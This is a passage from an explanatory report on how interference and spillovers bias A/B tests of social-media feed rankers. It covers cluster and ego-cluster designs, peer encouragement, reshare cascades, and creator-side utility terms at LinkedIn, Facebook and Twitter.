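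When SUTVA fails, a user's outcome could depend on the full list of treated users, and a test with a million users has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible lists. Researchers simplify this with an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces the list to the few facts that matter for one user. The share of treated contacts, $p_i$, is a simple exposure mapping.

With this mapping, researchers can try to estimate $\gamma$ from an ordinary A/B test, since some users happen to have more treated contacts than others. But the share of treated contacts varies little between users. For users with 200 contacts each, its standard deviation is only 3.5 percentage points, so about 95% of them will have between 43% and 57% of their contacts treated. Predicting outcomes at 0% and 100% then depends on the outcome changing linearly with the share.

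The mapping may also be wrong. A user's sister may affect them more than fifty acquaintances do, and friends of friends may affect them too. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews some newer methods that let distant users have small effects that fade with distance.

### Randomizing clusters of users

Another approach, cluster randomization, makes $p_i$ vary more. The platform divides its network into clusters of closely connected users and gives everyone in a cluster the same ranker. If no one had contacts outside their own cluster, $p_i$ would be 1 for every treated user and 0 for every control user, and the experiment would measure the correct effect, $\beta+\gamma$, or +2%.

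In practice, users also have contacts outside their own cluster. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ (rho) of each user's contacts belong to the user's own cluster, and the platform assigns the other contacts' clusters independently. The treated and control groups then differ by $\rho$ in their average share of treated contacts, so the expected result is $\beta+\rho\gamma$.

| Contacts inside the user's own cluster | Measured effect | True effect of a full launch |
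|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1% | +2% |
| 20% | −0.4% | +2% |
| 33.3% | 0% | +2% |
| 50% | +0.5% | +2% |
| 80% | +1.4% | +2% |
| 100% | +2% | +2% |

In this example, a platform whose clusters contain less than a third of its users' contacts would still conclude that the new ranker reduces activity.

Clustering also reduces statistical power, the ability to detect a real effect. People in the same cluster resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand unrelated users. If each cluster has $m$ users and their outcomes have a within-cluster correlation of $r$, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)r$. With clusters of 5,000 users, even a correlation of 0.001 makes the variance about six times as large. Merging clusters reduces leaks between them but leaves fewer units to randomize.

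In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (February 2026), Min, Yang and colleagues worked on both problems at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. They applied an algorithm called Balanced Louvain to a network of about 370 million users, in which ties have more weight between people who interact more, for example by sharing videos or sending messages.

The algorithm starts with each user in a separate cluster. It then repeatedly moves users into neighboring clusters wherever this makes the ties within clusters denser than expected by chance. The standard version of Louvain tends to create a few enormous clusters, so Min and colleagues subtract a penalty once a cluster passes half the maximum size, which they set at 250,000 users. If a cluster is still too big, the algorithm splits off its most weakly connected members. On Kuaishou, this produced 73,340 clusters with an average of about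 5,000 users.

The team then ran two simultaneous tests of the same change on a 2% sample of Kuaishou's users. One test randomized individual users and the other randomized clusters. The change was meant to get people to share more, and it combined a new video ranking with a new order of friends' icons in the sharing menu.

| Outcome | Users randomized | Clusters randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | +7.8% | +26.6% |
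| People who shared at least once | +5.0% | +14.8% |
| People who sent a message | +1.9% | +5.0% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.05% | +0.13% |

Min and colleagues attribute the gap to spillovers. Someone who receives a video often sends one back, and in the user-level test, half of the recipients in the experiment were in the control group. Min and colleagues mark the smaller retention figure as statistically significant in their table but call it insignificant in the text.

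Even the cluster test probably understates the effect of a full launch. By the paper's main measure of containment, 90% of treated users' shares stayed within the treated group. But this figure leaves out shares sent to people in neither group, who made up most of Kuaishou because only 2% of users were in the sample. Of all shares on the platform, only 44.7% stayed within a cluster. If the straight-line model above holds, a full launch would increase sharing by about 31% if 90% is the right measure of containment, and by about 50% if 44.7% is. These are rough extrapolations, and they depend heavily on how many shares leave the clusters.

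The loss of power was also severe. After 28 days, a plain comparison of clusters estimated the effect on retention in Kuaishou's main app at +0.17%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32% to +0.66%. To narrow the interval, the team predicted each group's retention from its behavior before the experiment and analyzed only the part that the prediction didn't explain. This removed 94% of the variance and gave an estimate of +0.12%, with an interval from just above 0 to +0.24%. Min and colleagues highlight day 28 of the 45-day test because the result first became significant then. Checking repeatedly for the first significant day raises the chance of a false positive above 5%, so the evidence for an effect is weaker than the interval suggests.

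### Ego clusters and experiments on producers

In an ego-cluster experiment, the platform chooses individual users to measure, called egos, instead of dividing up the whole network. For each ego, it changes the feeds of all of that user's contacts, called alters, or of none of them. The ego's own feed uses the same ranker either way. In the model, $p_i$ goes from 0 to 1 while $Z_i$ stays at 0, so the comparison isolates $\gamma$, the +3%. The platform can add this to the −1% from an ordinary A/B test if neither the direct effect nor the spillover depends on the other. LinkedIn has used ego clusters to measure how changes to readers' feeds affect the people who post.

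The main drawback is that the design needs many users. A test with 100,000 egos who have 200 contacts each needs 20 million alters, and none of them can be a contact of both a treated ego and a control ego. Such overlaps are common in a dense network. The platform can tolerate some, which lets effects leak between the groups again, or choose egos with few contacts, who may not be typical. The design also measures effects only one step away in the network. If the new ranker changes how alters treat their other friends, the experiment doesn't measure how those friends respond.

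Platforms can also randomize producers, the people who write the posts. Every viewer's feed then favors posts from the treated producers, and the platform measures whether those producers post more. Facebook has run experiments of this kind. These experiments directly measure how producers benefit from attention, but producers compete for the same places in feeds, so favoring some takes places from others.

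Suppose a boost gives each treated author 10 more views, all taken from posts by other authors. If half of the authors are treated, each control author loses 10 views, so the measured effect is +20 views. If the platform then boosts everyone, nobody gains, because the total number of views hasn't changed. Treating only 1% of authors would protect the control group, but the test would still show a gain of about 10 views that disappears at full launch. Interference exaggerates the benefit in this example, whereas it hid a benefit in the earlier one.

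### Encouraging friends to respond

Peer encouragement avoids part of this problem by changing the feed very little. In *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016) studied how getting more likes and comments affects what people do on Facebook. They couldn't make people comment on their friends' posts, so they made commenting slightly easier.

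The experiment ran for three weeks in September and October 2012, when all three authors' data came from Facebook and two of them worked there. It measured 48.9 million egos, whose posts appeared to about 905 million friends. The researchers randomly assigned each ego to one version of two features:

- On posts without any comments yet, friends saw an open comment box always, sometimes or never.
- On posts that already had comments, friends saw either the comments themselves or just a count.

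Because the assignment followed the author, one viewer could see an open comment box under Maria's post but not under her cousin's. This design gives more precise estimates than encouraging people to comment in general, because two authors who share all their friends can still be in different groups. In simulations, it reduced standard errors by between 20% and more than 90%.

These features increased the feedback egos received by only 0.2% to 1.3%. To find the effect of the feedback itself, the researchers used the encouragement as an instrumental variable, comparing how much it changed the egos' behavior with how much it changed the feedback. For example, if an open comment box brings an author 1% more feedback and the author then posts 0.07% more, a 10% increase in feedback corresponds to 0.7% more posts.

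| Behavior of people who get 10% more feedback | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| New posts | +0.7% |
| Likes given to others | +1.1% |
| Comments given to others | +1.1% |
| Comments on their own posts | +9.6% |
| Likes of comments on their own posts | +10.5% |

The increase in feedback to others means that activity can spread from user to user. If everyone started with 10% more feedback and the 1.1% increase held across the platform, people would pass on another 1.1%, then about 0.1%, and so on, for a total of about 11.2%. This spread would add only about an eighth to the original increase.

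The calculation assumes that the encouragement affects authors only by changing how much feedback they get. This seems reasonable because authors didn't see the changed comment boxes on their friends' screens, but it could fail if the boxes also led to quicker or shallower comments. Eckles and colleagues also had to assume that egos didn't affect each other much, though they expected this to be partly false because the egos interact and make up a large part of one network. The result for posting remained statistically significant when they allowed for substantial interference between egos.

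When the researchers ignored the randomization and compared people who got more feedback with people who got less, the apparent effects on posting and on feedback to others were four to six times as large as the experimental estimates. Sociable people both get more comments and write more posts, so a platform that estimated its score terms from ordinary usage data would greatly overvalue feedback.

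The encouragement in this design is so weak that even studies of hundreds of thousands of people would often be too small. The experiment also couldn't separate the effects of different types of feedback, so it's unclear whether a hostile comment has the same effect as a friendly one. It's also unclear whether people gave more feedback out of reciprocity or just because notifications brought them back to Facebook.

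### Following shares through several rounds

Eckles and colleagues measured one step, from the friends to the author. In a July 2026 paper, Cheng and colleagues tried to count all the later steps when people pass a post on. Two of the four researchers work at Tencent, which owns the Chinese messaging platform Weixin. The team tested the method on a large, unnamed social network.

They divide views into two kinds. In a discovered view, someone finds a post through recommendations or search. In a shared view, someone sees it because another user passed it on. Let $D$ be the average number of shared views that a user causes by passing on discovered posts, and let $q$ be the average number of further shared views that each shared view leads to. As long as $q$ is below 1, the total is

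$$D(1+q+q^2+\cdots)=\frac{D}{1-q}$$

Suppose under the old design, every 100 users cause 50 shared views in the first round, and $q$ is 0.2. The total is 50/0.8, or 62.5. A new design raises the first round to 55 and $q$ to 0.25. If everyone has the new design, the total is 55/0.75, or 73.3. The true gain is 10.8 views per 100 users.

An ordinary A/B test that credits each user with the views their own shares cause would find a gain of only about 8.4. Treated users receive too few posts to pass on, because many of their friends still have the old design, while control users receive extra posts from treated friends. Cheng and colleagues instead estimate $D$ and $q$ separately in each group and apply the formula to each group's estimates. This requires only records of who shared what with whom, so the platform doesn't have to map its network or form clusters.

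In a real test of an interface meant to encourage sharing, Cheng and colleagues' method estimated an increase of 0.55% ($p=0.005$). The ordinary comparison estimated 0.29% ($p=0.12$), which isn't statistically significant. The platform launched the interface to everyone. Cheng and colleagues say usage before and after the launch confirmed the benefit, but they don't give figures.

The method assumes that $q$ is the same for all users and posts, which is untrue, since most posts get few or no reshares and a few spread widely. In simulations with 50,000 users who differed in how much they shared, the estimates were still nearly unbiased. The method also assumes that the new design changes only how people send posts. Like downstream MSI, it counts what follows a reshare but does not measure whether anyone is better off, so an insult that people reshare five times adds to $D/(1-q)$ in the same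 way as a recipe.

### When the recommender learns from the test

Besides passing from person to person, spillovers can pass between strangers through a recommender, because it learns from what everyone watches. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, June 2026) studies a case where a very small change seems to have altered what the recommender showed people for weeks.

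In the spring of 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform got 28 celebrities to record friendly videos telling viewers to go to bed. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When a treated user opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos until one appeared in the user's feed. The bonus then stopped, so the treatment changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user is shown in a day.

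The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 control users. During the week of the campaign, the treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their night use was still 3.6% higher. These averages include all treated users, although only 18% of them got a reminder, compared with 2% of control users.

Luo and colleagues favor the explanation that the bonus revealed a taste the recommender had missed. The recommender had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that these users liked them. Once these users watched a reminder, the recommender began to offer them more entertainment. Games took up 3.9% more of the treated users' recommendations than of the control group's, and books took up 2.4% less. The categories that gained most were those that celebrity fans already watched. Viewing time for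 live streams, which the video ranker doesn't control, showed no change.

The researchers couldn't look inside the recommender, so they inferred from the videos it showed that it had adapted. The reminders may also have worked as advertisements for celebrities. Luo and colleagues argue against this because people became more willing to watch recommended videos in almost every category, including those unrelated to celebrities. Another possible explanation is that treated users stayed up later for some reason. The ranker takes the time of day into account, so this would change the mix of videos they saw even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them.

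If the recommender did learn, the control group's feeds may have shifted too, since parts of the model use data from all users. A popular reminder video could also have risen in everyone's rankings. Luo and colleagues think these effects were small, because the platform treated only 10% of its users and personalizes feeds mostly from each user's own history. They describe their estimates as lower bounds, reasoning that any shift in the control group would have been in the same direction as the shift in the treated group.

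Neither clusters nor ego clusters solve this problem, because the people affected may not be connected to each other. To solve it, a platform would have to train a separate recommender for each group, using only that group's data.

### What the 2020 reshare experiment can and can't say

The best-known test of reshares, the 2020 election experiment, has the same limitation as an ordinary A/B test. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran it from September 24 to December 23 and reported it in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*. Removing reshares from people's feeds had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

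In a separate analysis of this and two related experiments, Cunningham (2023) puts the margin of error for affective polarization at about ±0.03 standard deviations, so the finding about individuals is fairly precise. Removing reshares did lower people's knowledge of the news, by 0.07 standard deviations, which is one of the drawbacks a platform would have to weigh if it limited reshares for everyone.

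But the treated users' friends still saw reshares in their own feeds, argued about them and brought them up in conversation, and politicians had no reason to change what they posted. In the model, the experiment estimates $\beta$ when $p_i$ is close to zero and provides no information about $\gamma$. The same is true of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative rankers on the feeds of individual volunteers.

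One of the papers from Meta's 2020 election project says that its design "cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning effects that appear once everyone has adjusted to a change. Munger quotes this in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* and asks what such a study does tell us, if not what people want to know. It measures what happens to one person whose own feed changes, and this rules out some theories. Participants answered the questions about polarization after an average of about six weeks without reshares. If that made people much less hostile to the other party, the experiment should have found it.

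Cunningham roughly guessed that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times as large as the effects the experiments measured, partly because the experiments were short, changed only some of what people saw, and left out friends and family. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about the largest the experiments couldn't rule out, would then become 0.3 to 0.6. For comparison, affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years.

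The multiplier makes a large effect possible but isn't evidence for one. Cunningham himself doubts that social media caused most of the increase in polarization, because polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and other countries haven't consistently shown the same trend.

### Simulating partial and full launches

The most direct way to measure how effects grow with coverage would be to give a new ranker to 10% of users in some regions and 90% in others, then compare the *untreated* users. With $\gamma=3\%$, untreated users in the 90% regions would be 2.4% more active than those in the 10% regions. Platforms rarely publish such experiments, so some researchers use simulations instead.

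In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (October 2026), Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello built a model of Italian political Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In the model's first stage, a simulated recommender decides which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, based on how often those accounts post and what similar users retweeted. In the second, the user retweets some of these posts, with probabilities that depend on what the user retweeted the month before. The researchers fitted six parameters to each month's real retweets, then changed the parameters to simulate an intervention applied to between 10% and 100% of users.

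In simulations by Pisani and colleagues, giving every user a chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user per month. It also reduced segregation, the extent to which accounts split into groups with separate audiences, in every simulation. When only 10% of users had the chronological feed, segregation still fell in 86% of simulations. Teaching users to recognize manipulation cut retweets by about as much (1.6) but left segregation almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that, among the interventions they simulated, changing the feed reshaped the debate more than changing users' habits did.

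Some of the difference may be because the training affected only posts from untrustworthy sources, while the new feed affected every post. The model also tracked real engagement from month to month more closely (a correlation of 0.86) than it tracked segregation (0.61). Users in the model can't start retweeting an account that they hadn't retweeted the month before.

The biggest gap in the model is that politicians and news outlets post exactly what they posted in reality, whatever the ranker does. So it can show how audiences would regroup around existing posts, but not whether a party like the Polish one would go back to writing positive posts. It also measures segregation by who retweets whom, and that can fall without people disliking their opponents any less.

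### Effects that remain hard to measure

Some effects take longer to appear than most experiments last. In the 2020 test of a chronological feed, people used Facebook much less. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* suggests that the decline built up over months, as people who logged in less posted less, got fewer likes and comments, and then logged in even less. A two-week test would measure only the start of this decline. In cluster designs, however, longer tests allow more spillover between clusters as people make new friends.

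Effects on norms are even harder to measure, because if users come to see insults as normal on a platform, they do so in both the treatment and control groups. Clusters don't help much with public figures, because a politician writes one post for the whole country and can't vary its tone by cluster. Researchers can compare countries, or the periods before and after a launch, but other events can affect the results, as in the studies of Facebook's 2018 change, which coincided with an Italian election.

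People without accounts aren't in either group, so if a post leads someone to threaten a neighbor who isn't on the platform, the platform's logs won't show the harm. A platform could randomize whole cities and look for differences in police reports or school surveys. But a country has far fewer cities than Kuaishou has clusters, and serious harm from any one ranking change is likely to be rare, so this test would detect only very large effects.

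Even a well-measured spillover is an average, but ranking a feed requires a value for each post and viewer. One finding is that 10% more feedback leads to 0.7% more posts. For someone who posts twice a week and gets 10 likes or comments, one more like is a 10% increase and should lead to about 0.014 extra posts a week. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking the post, showing it to that viewer should lead to about 0.00028 extra posts a week on average. For someone who posts as often but gets 10,000 likes or comments, the effect would be a thousandth as large.

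This calculation assumes that the percentages are the same for newcomers and celebrities, which the Facebook experiment didn't establish. It also doesn't measure how much an extra post is worth to its author or to the people who read it. And the average may combine opposite effects, with friendly comments encouraging some people to post and cruel ones driving others away. A ranker that gave every predicted comment the average value would then reward cruel comments too.

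## LinkedIn and Facebook: directing audience feedback to people who will keep posting

One more like makes little difference to someone who already gets thousands, but it may persuade a newcomer to post again. LinkedIn and Facebook have both tried to predict how much each author's posting depends on feedback, so that their rankers could direct likes and comments to the people who would post more as a result.

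Suppose Maria likes a colleague's first post about learning to weld. The like encourages the colleague to write a second post, and a stranger learns something from it. Lada, Liu and colleagues at Facebook call the stranger's gain a positive externality in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022). They wanted Facebook's feed to take that gain into account.

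### A model with two viewers and two producers

Their simplest model has two viewers, A and B, who each see one post a day for two days. On the first day, producer 1 offers a post worth $v_1$ to either viewer, and producer 2 offers one worth less, $v_2$. Producer 1 won't post on the second day, whatever happens. Producer 2 will post again, but only if at least one viewer sees and likes the first post. Value on the second day counts $\beta$ times as much as value on the first, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

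Let $v_1$ be 0.8, $v_2$ be 0.5 and $\beta$ be 0.9.

| Who sees producer 2's post on day one | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| A only | 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 | 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

A ranker that considers only the first day shows both viewers the better post and leaves them with nothing to read on the second. It should show producer 2's post to one viewer if

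$$(1+\beta)v_2>v_1$$

which holds here, since 0.95 is more than 0.8. Under this condition even viewer A comes out ahead. But B does better still without giving anything up, so each viewer would prefer the other to be the one who encourages producer 2. The ranker can simply choose one of them.

The condition is stricter than necessary if the platform wants the highest total, because it leaves out B's gain of $\beta v_2$. If we count both viewers, the condition becomes $(1+2\beta)v_2>v_1$. If $v_2$ is only 0.3, A gets 0.57 instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.23, while B gains 0.27. The total rises by 0.04, but A now does get a worse feed for B's benefit.

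This reasoning assumes that the second day's feed would be empty without producer 2. If the viewers could see another post worth 0.4 that day, a new post worth 0.5 would add only 0.1. In the original example, A would then lose 0.3 on the first day and the two viewers would together gain 0.18 on the second, so the ranker should choose producer 1. Lada and colleagues' general version accounts for this by counting only posts that reach the top positions in someone's feed.

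The model also leaves out the author's pleasure in being liked. It adds up only viewers' satisfaction, so a like matters because it leads the author to post again.

### LinkedIn's creator-side utility

LinkedIn put the author's interests directly into the ranking score. Its internal research in 2018 found that the top 1% of power users got much of the attention on the platform, according to E-Commerce Times. That year it introduced a simple rule to help authors who got little feedback, and later replaced it with a predictive model. *Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2019) describes both.

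For a viewer $j$ and a post $k$ by author $i$, the score is

$$\text{score}(j,k)=\alpha\,U(j,k)+(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{feedback}\mid j,k)\,C_i$$

$U(j,k)$ is consumer utility, the expected value of the post to the viewer. The probability is the chance that the viewer will like, comment on or reshare the post. $C_i$ is creator-side utility, the author's benefit from one more response. The platform chooses $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to set how much the viewer's side counts.

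Dividing by $\alpha$ turns this into the adjusted score from the start of the report, with $\lambda=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ and the author as the only other person whose interests count.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a viewer has a 5% chance of responding to either of two posts. A popular author's post is worth 0.030 to the viewer and a newcomer's is worth 0.028. One more response is worth 0.05 to the newcomer but only 0.0003 to the popular author. The newcomer's post scores 0.014 + 0.00125, or 0.01525, and the popular author's scores about 0.01501, so the newcomer's post ranks first. If the viewer had only a 1% chance of responding to the newcomer's post, it would score 0.01425 and rank second. The bonus therefore favors showing newcomers' posts to the people most likely to respond to them.

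Under the simple rule, $C_i$ was $e^{-E(a_i)}$, where $E(a_i)$ is how much feedback LinkedIn expected the author to get. $C_i$ was 1 for an author expected to get no responses, 0.37 for one expected to get a single response and 0.007 for one expected to get five. In effect, the rule helped only people whose posts would otherwise get almost no response. LinkedIn tested it partly by measuring "first likes given", which Packt's *Creator-Side Optimization* explains as how often viewers liked posts that had no likes yet.

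### Predicting who will post again

The simple rule treated all authors with the same expected feedback alike. Tu and colleagues replaced it with an estimate of each author's feedback sensitivity, which is how much one more piece of feedback raises the probability that the author will post in the next week.

LinkedIn trained a model on a month of data sampled from about 100 million active users. The model uses each user's profile, network, activity and feedback over the past month to predict whether they will post at least once in the following week. LinkedIn then varies the amount of feedback in the input to see how the prediction changes. If an author's predicted chance of posting is 10% with no feedback, 15% with one response, 23% with five and 26% with twenty, then the first response adds 5 percentage points, the next four add an average of 2 each, and the last fifteen add an average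 of 0.2 each.

These estimates are noisy for people who rarely post, so LinkedIn fits a smooth curve to them:

$$C_i=e^{b_i+\tau_iE(a_i)}$$

The number $b_i$ sets the author's sensitivity when expected feedback is zero, and $\tau_i$, normally negative, sets how fast that sensitivity falls as expected feedback rises. LinkedIn can calculate both once a day and look up the latest expected feedback when it ranks a feed.

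One likely reason for the decay is that newcomers want to know whether anybody is listening, and they find out from the first few responses. Another is that LinkedIn measures only whether someone posts, a yes-or-no outcome that Tu and colleagues used because the number of posts by frequent authors was very noisy. Someone who posts every day is almost certain to post next week, so feedback can hardly raise that probability, even if it would lead to ten posts instead of seven. This ceiling doesn't explain all of the decay, since a plain logistic curve, which also levels off near 100%, didn't fit the data.

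People who visited LinkedIn about once a month were much more sensitive than daily or weekly visitors. People who had contributed nothing in the past four weeks were also much more sensitive than those who had contributed something.

Nobody randomized the feedback, so these estimates may be biased. Someone who has just changed jobs may get many congratulations and also have more to write about next week, whether or not anyone responds. People with one like probably posted that month, so comparing them with people who got no feedback may partly compare those who posted with those who didn't. The model accounts for past activity, which should remove some of this bias, but Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address unobserved causes of posting.

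In the 2012 Facebook experiment by Eckles and colleagues, comparisons that ignored the randomization made feedback look four to six times as effective as it was. A similar error would matter little if it were the same for every author, because LinkedIn could correct for it by changing $\alpha$. If the error varied between authors, the ranker would send feedback to the wrong people. The model scored 0.756 on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but this doesn't rule out such variation, because the score measures how well the model predicts who will post, not how well it predicts who will post *because of* a like.

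### What LinkedIn's tests found

LinkedIn used ego clusters to measure the effects on authors. It compared the simple rule with a score that had no creator-side term, then compared the model with the simple rule. In the table, $p$ is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the change had no effect.

| Outcome | Simple rule compared with no term | Model compared with simple rule |
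|---|---|---|
| Creators who kept posting (weekly) | +5.26% (p = 0.02) | +3.5% (p = 0.19) |
| Public contributors who got a response (daily) | not reported | +4.9% (p = 0.03) |
| Likes, comments and shares, mobile feed | +4.99% (p = 0.01) | no clear change |
| Likes, comments and shares, desktop feed | no clear change | +9.72% (p = 0.03) |
| People who commented (weekly) | no clear change | +2.98% (p = 0.04) |
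| Reshares | no clear change | +12.04% (p = 0.04) |

The best evidence that the approach works is the 5.26% increase in creators who kept posting, which came from the crude rule. The $p$-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly +0.8% to +9.7%. For the model's further 3.5% increase, the interval is about −1.7% to +8.7%, so the model may have added nothing. It more clearly spread responses to more people. That is a necessary first step, but the new score rewarded almost exactly that, so it is little evidence of whether those people went on to post.

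Most of the other results for the model have $p$-values of 0.03 or 0.04. With this many outcomes, one or two such results could easily appear by chance. It's also odd that the effect on feed activity was clear only on mobile for the rule and only on desktop for the model. But overlaps between ego clusters probably made the measured effects too small.

LinkedIn chose $\alpha$ so that viewers' own activity would not suffer much, and it actually rose a little. At one setting of the model, 0.47% more people liked, commented or shared (p = 0.0005). Tu and colleagues suggest this happened because the new term contains the probability of feedback, so it favors posts that viewers are likely to respond to. That explanation doesn't depend on helping the right authors, so LinkedIn could have checked it by running the same score with the authors' sensitivities shuffled at random.

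### Facebook's experiment on producers

Facebook did run a randomized experiment. Lada and colleagues showed the posts of a random 2% of producers to more of their followers, then compared these producers with another random 2%. The treated producers got 26% more likes and 9% more comments, and they posted 0.19% more.

That is a very small response, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. At the rate found in the 2012 experiment (0.7% more posts for 10% more feedback), the extra likes and comments should have raised posting by 0.6% to 1.8%. The difference may be due to who was posting. The earlier experiment covered ordinary users, while Lada and colleagues describe producers as professional creators with followers. Professionals may post on a schedule regardless of how much feedback they get.

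A small average could still hide a few producers who respond strongly. To find them, Facebook trained three models:

1. A model trained only on the treated producers predicts how much a producer will post with the extra distribution, using facts from before the experiment such as follower count and past posting.
2. A model trained only on the control producers predicts how much the same producer will post without it.
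3. Facebook subtracts the control prediction from the treated one for every producer, then trains a third model to predict this difference from the same facts.

If the models predict that a gardening Page will post 3.2 times a week with the boost and 3.1 times without it, the estimated effect is 0.1 posts a week. The method needs both predictions because nobody can observe the same Page with and without the boost in the same week.

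Lada and colleagues report that the third model's error was about 74% of the baseline error, which they take as a sign that it was learning something valid. But the model learns from the difference between two predictions, not from observed effects, so a low error means that it reproduces that difference well. It would do so even if the difference were mostly noise.

In their other, more useful check, they split the producers into two groups using the model's most important feature. Posting rose by 0.11% (±0.17%) in one group and by 1.5% (±1.1%) in the other. If those margins are 95% intervals, the more responsive group's true effect could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%, and the other group's could be zero. The groups seem to differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. And since the split uses one feature instead of the model's own score, it doesn't test whether the model ranks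 producers correctly. Lada and colleagues recommend testing that on producers held back from training, but they report results only for the single feature.

If both groups come from the main experiment, the overall figure of 0.19% implies that the responsive group wrote only about 6% of the posts. Most of the extra distribution would then have gone to people who hardly reacted to it.

Facebook used these models in its feed, giving each producer a score that affected how their posts ranked. A small holdout group got the average score instead, so that Facebook could keep retraining the model on producers whose distribution it hadn't adjusted. Lada and colleagues advise using stable facts, such as follower counts, because producers who can't roughly predict their audience may stop putting in effort. They also describe a more cautious approach, in which staff use the scores only to help judge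 other proposed changes to the feed. They don't report whether viewers were more satisfied after either change, although the aim was long-run value to viewers.

### A larger boost on Twitter

Twitter tested a much stronger boost in September 2021. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2024) studied 4.9 million users. For a third of them, Twitter multiplied the scores of all their tweets by 16 for about two weeks. All three authors worked for Twitter at the time, two of them as consultants.

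On average, boosted users received 724 likes, retweets and replies during the experiment, compared with 269 for the control group. In the two weeks after the boost ended, the boosted users spent 1% more time on Twitter, wrote 1.7% more tweets and gave others 1.9% more engagement. They had received about 170% more engagement, so tweeting rose by about 0.1% for every 10% increase in engagement received, close to what Facebook found with its producers.

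The boost worked unevenly, which the averages don't show. The median user received eight responses in both groups, so the boost seems to have done little for typical users and a great deal for some who already tweeted heavily. Mummalaneni and colleagues therefore used a machine-learning method that estimates each user's response to one more engagement and accounts for the boost bringing some people far more engagement than others. They estimate that one extra engagement leads to 0.042 more tweets on average, but the median estimate is 0.009, and for at least a quarter of users the estimate is negative.

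Multiplying those figures together greatly overstates the effect. If each of the 456 extra engagements had led to 0.042 more tweets, boosted users would have written 19 more tweets each, but they wrote only 0.66 more. Both results can be right if people who get hundreds of extra likes barely react to each one, the same decay LinkedIn found. But the estimates for ordinary users then depend heavily on the model, because the experiment gave many of them little extra engagement to react to.

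The 1% of users whose time on Twitter was predicted to increase most after one more engagement would each stay 2.4 minutes longer, compared with 0.12 minutes for everyone else. They tended to have older accounts and more followers but to use Twitter less regularly. This resembles LinkedIn's finding about occasional visitors and suggests that feedback is most useful for bringing back people who are starting to use a platform less. It doesn't support simply favoring the least active users, which was one of Twitter's approaches at the time. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one extra engagement for each of the most responsive 1% would add 114,894 minutes of use, compared with 6,102 for the least active 1%. This gap is probably overstated because the same model selected the responsive users and predicted their responses, so any overestimates affect both steps.

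Which users a platform should encourage also depends on what it wants them to do. Mummalaneni and colleagues found that relatively inactive users were the best targets for increasing likes given to others, while a broader set of users was better for increasing tweets.

They propose multiplying the viewer's predicted engagement by $1+\lambda\theta$, where $\theta$ is the author's response to one more engagement. This is LinkedIn's formula when a post's value to the viewer is just the chance of feedback. If $\theta$ were the same for everyone, the order of posts wouldn't change. All the benefit comes from moving attention away from authors who would respond little and toward authors who would respond more, so the platform has to be able to tell them apart. Mummalaneni and colleagues warn that the authors who lose attention may post less, but they don't subtract that loss from their estimates.

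### What another post is worth

Tu and colleagues use posting as a proxy for the value authors get from LinkedIn, assuming that people who find the platform valuable will keep creating. That is reasonable for someone who shares ideas for fun and stops when nobody answers. It works badly for someone who writes about a bereavement, gets forty kind replies and has no reason to post again. The creator-side utility of those replies would be close to zero, even though they may matter more to the author than any others that year. The utility would be high for an author who has come to need the likes and posts more after each one without enjoying it.

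Mummalaneni and colleagues make a similar leap when they call an author's extra activity "incremental utility". They also say they don't know whether the people who respond do so because they enjoy the attention or because they hope to make money from it.

The measures also treat all feedback alike. Twitter added up likes, retweets and replies regardless of what the replies said, and Tu and colleagues left differences between likes, comments and reshares for later work. If insulted authors post again to defend themselves, LinkedIn's model could even learn to treat insults as a benefit to authors.

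For readers, the value of another post depends on what it replaces. Facebook's experiment counted how much producers posted, and Lada and colleagues mention the quality of posts only as a possible extension. According to RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*, LinkedIn's engineers say that one feed request selects about 3,000 candidate posts from a member's network, plus 2,000 from outside it. Most people therefore don't face the empty second-day feed of the two-viewer model, and one more article on leadership probably adds very little.

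The case is stronger for posts that have no substitute, such as news from a friend, which a stranger's post can't replace. Facebook's staff were worried about these posts when they saw personal updates declining before 2018. A platform could account for this by multiplying an author's feedback sensitivity by the predicted net value of their next post, which is its value to readers minus the value of whatever it would displace from their feeds. Neither LinkedIn's score nor Facebook's published estimate includes that step.

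### Creator-side terms in current feeds

LinkedIn used to publicize this part of its ranking. E-Commerce Times listed "creator side optimization" among the company's four main criteria, and a spokesperson quoted in MarTech's *LinkedIn lifts the hood on its news feed algorithm* said LinkedIn could predict how joining a conversation would affect a member's network. LinkedIn has since rebuilt the feed, so the results from 2018 and 2019 describe an earlier version.

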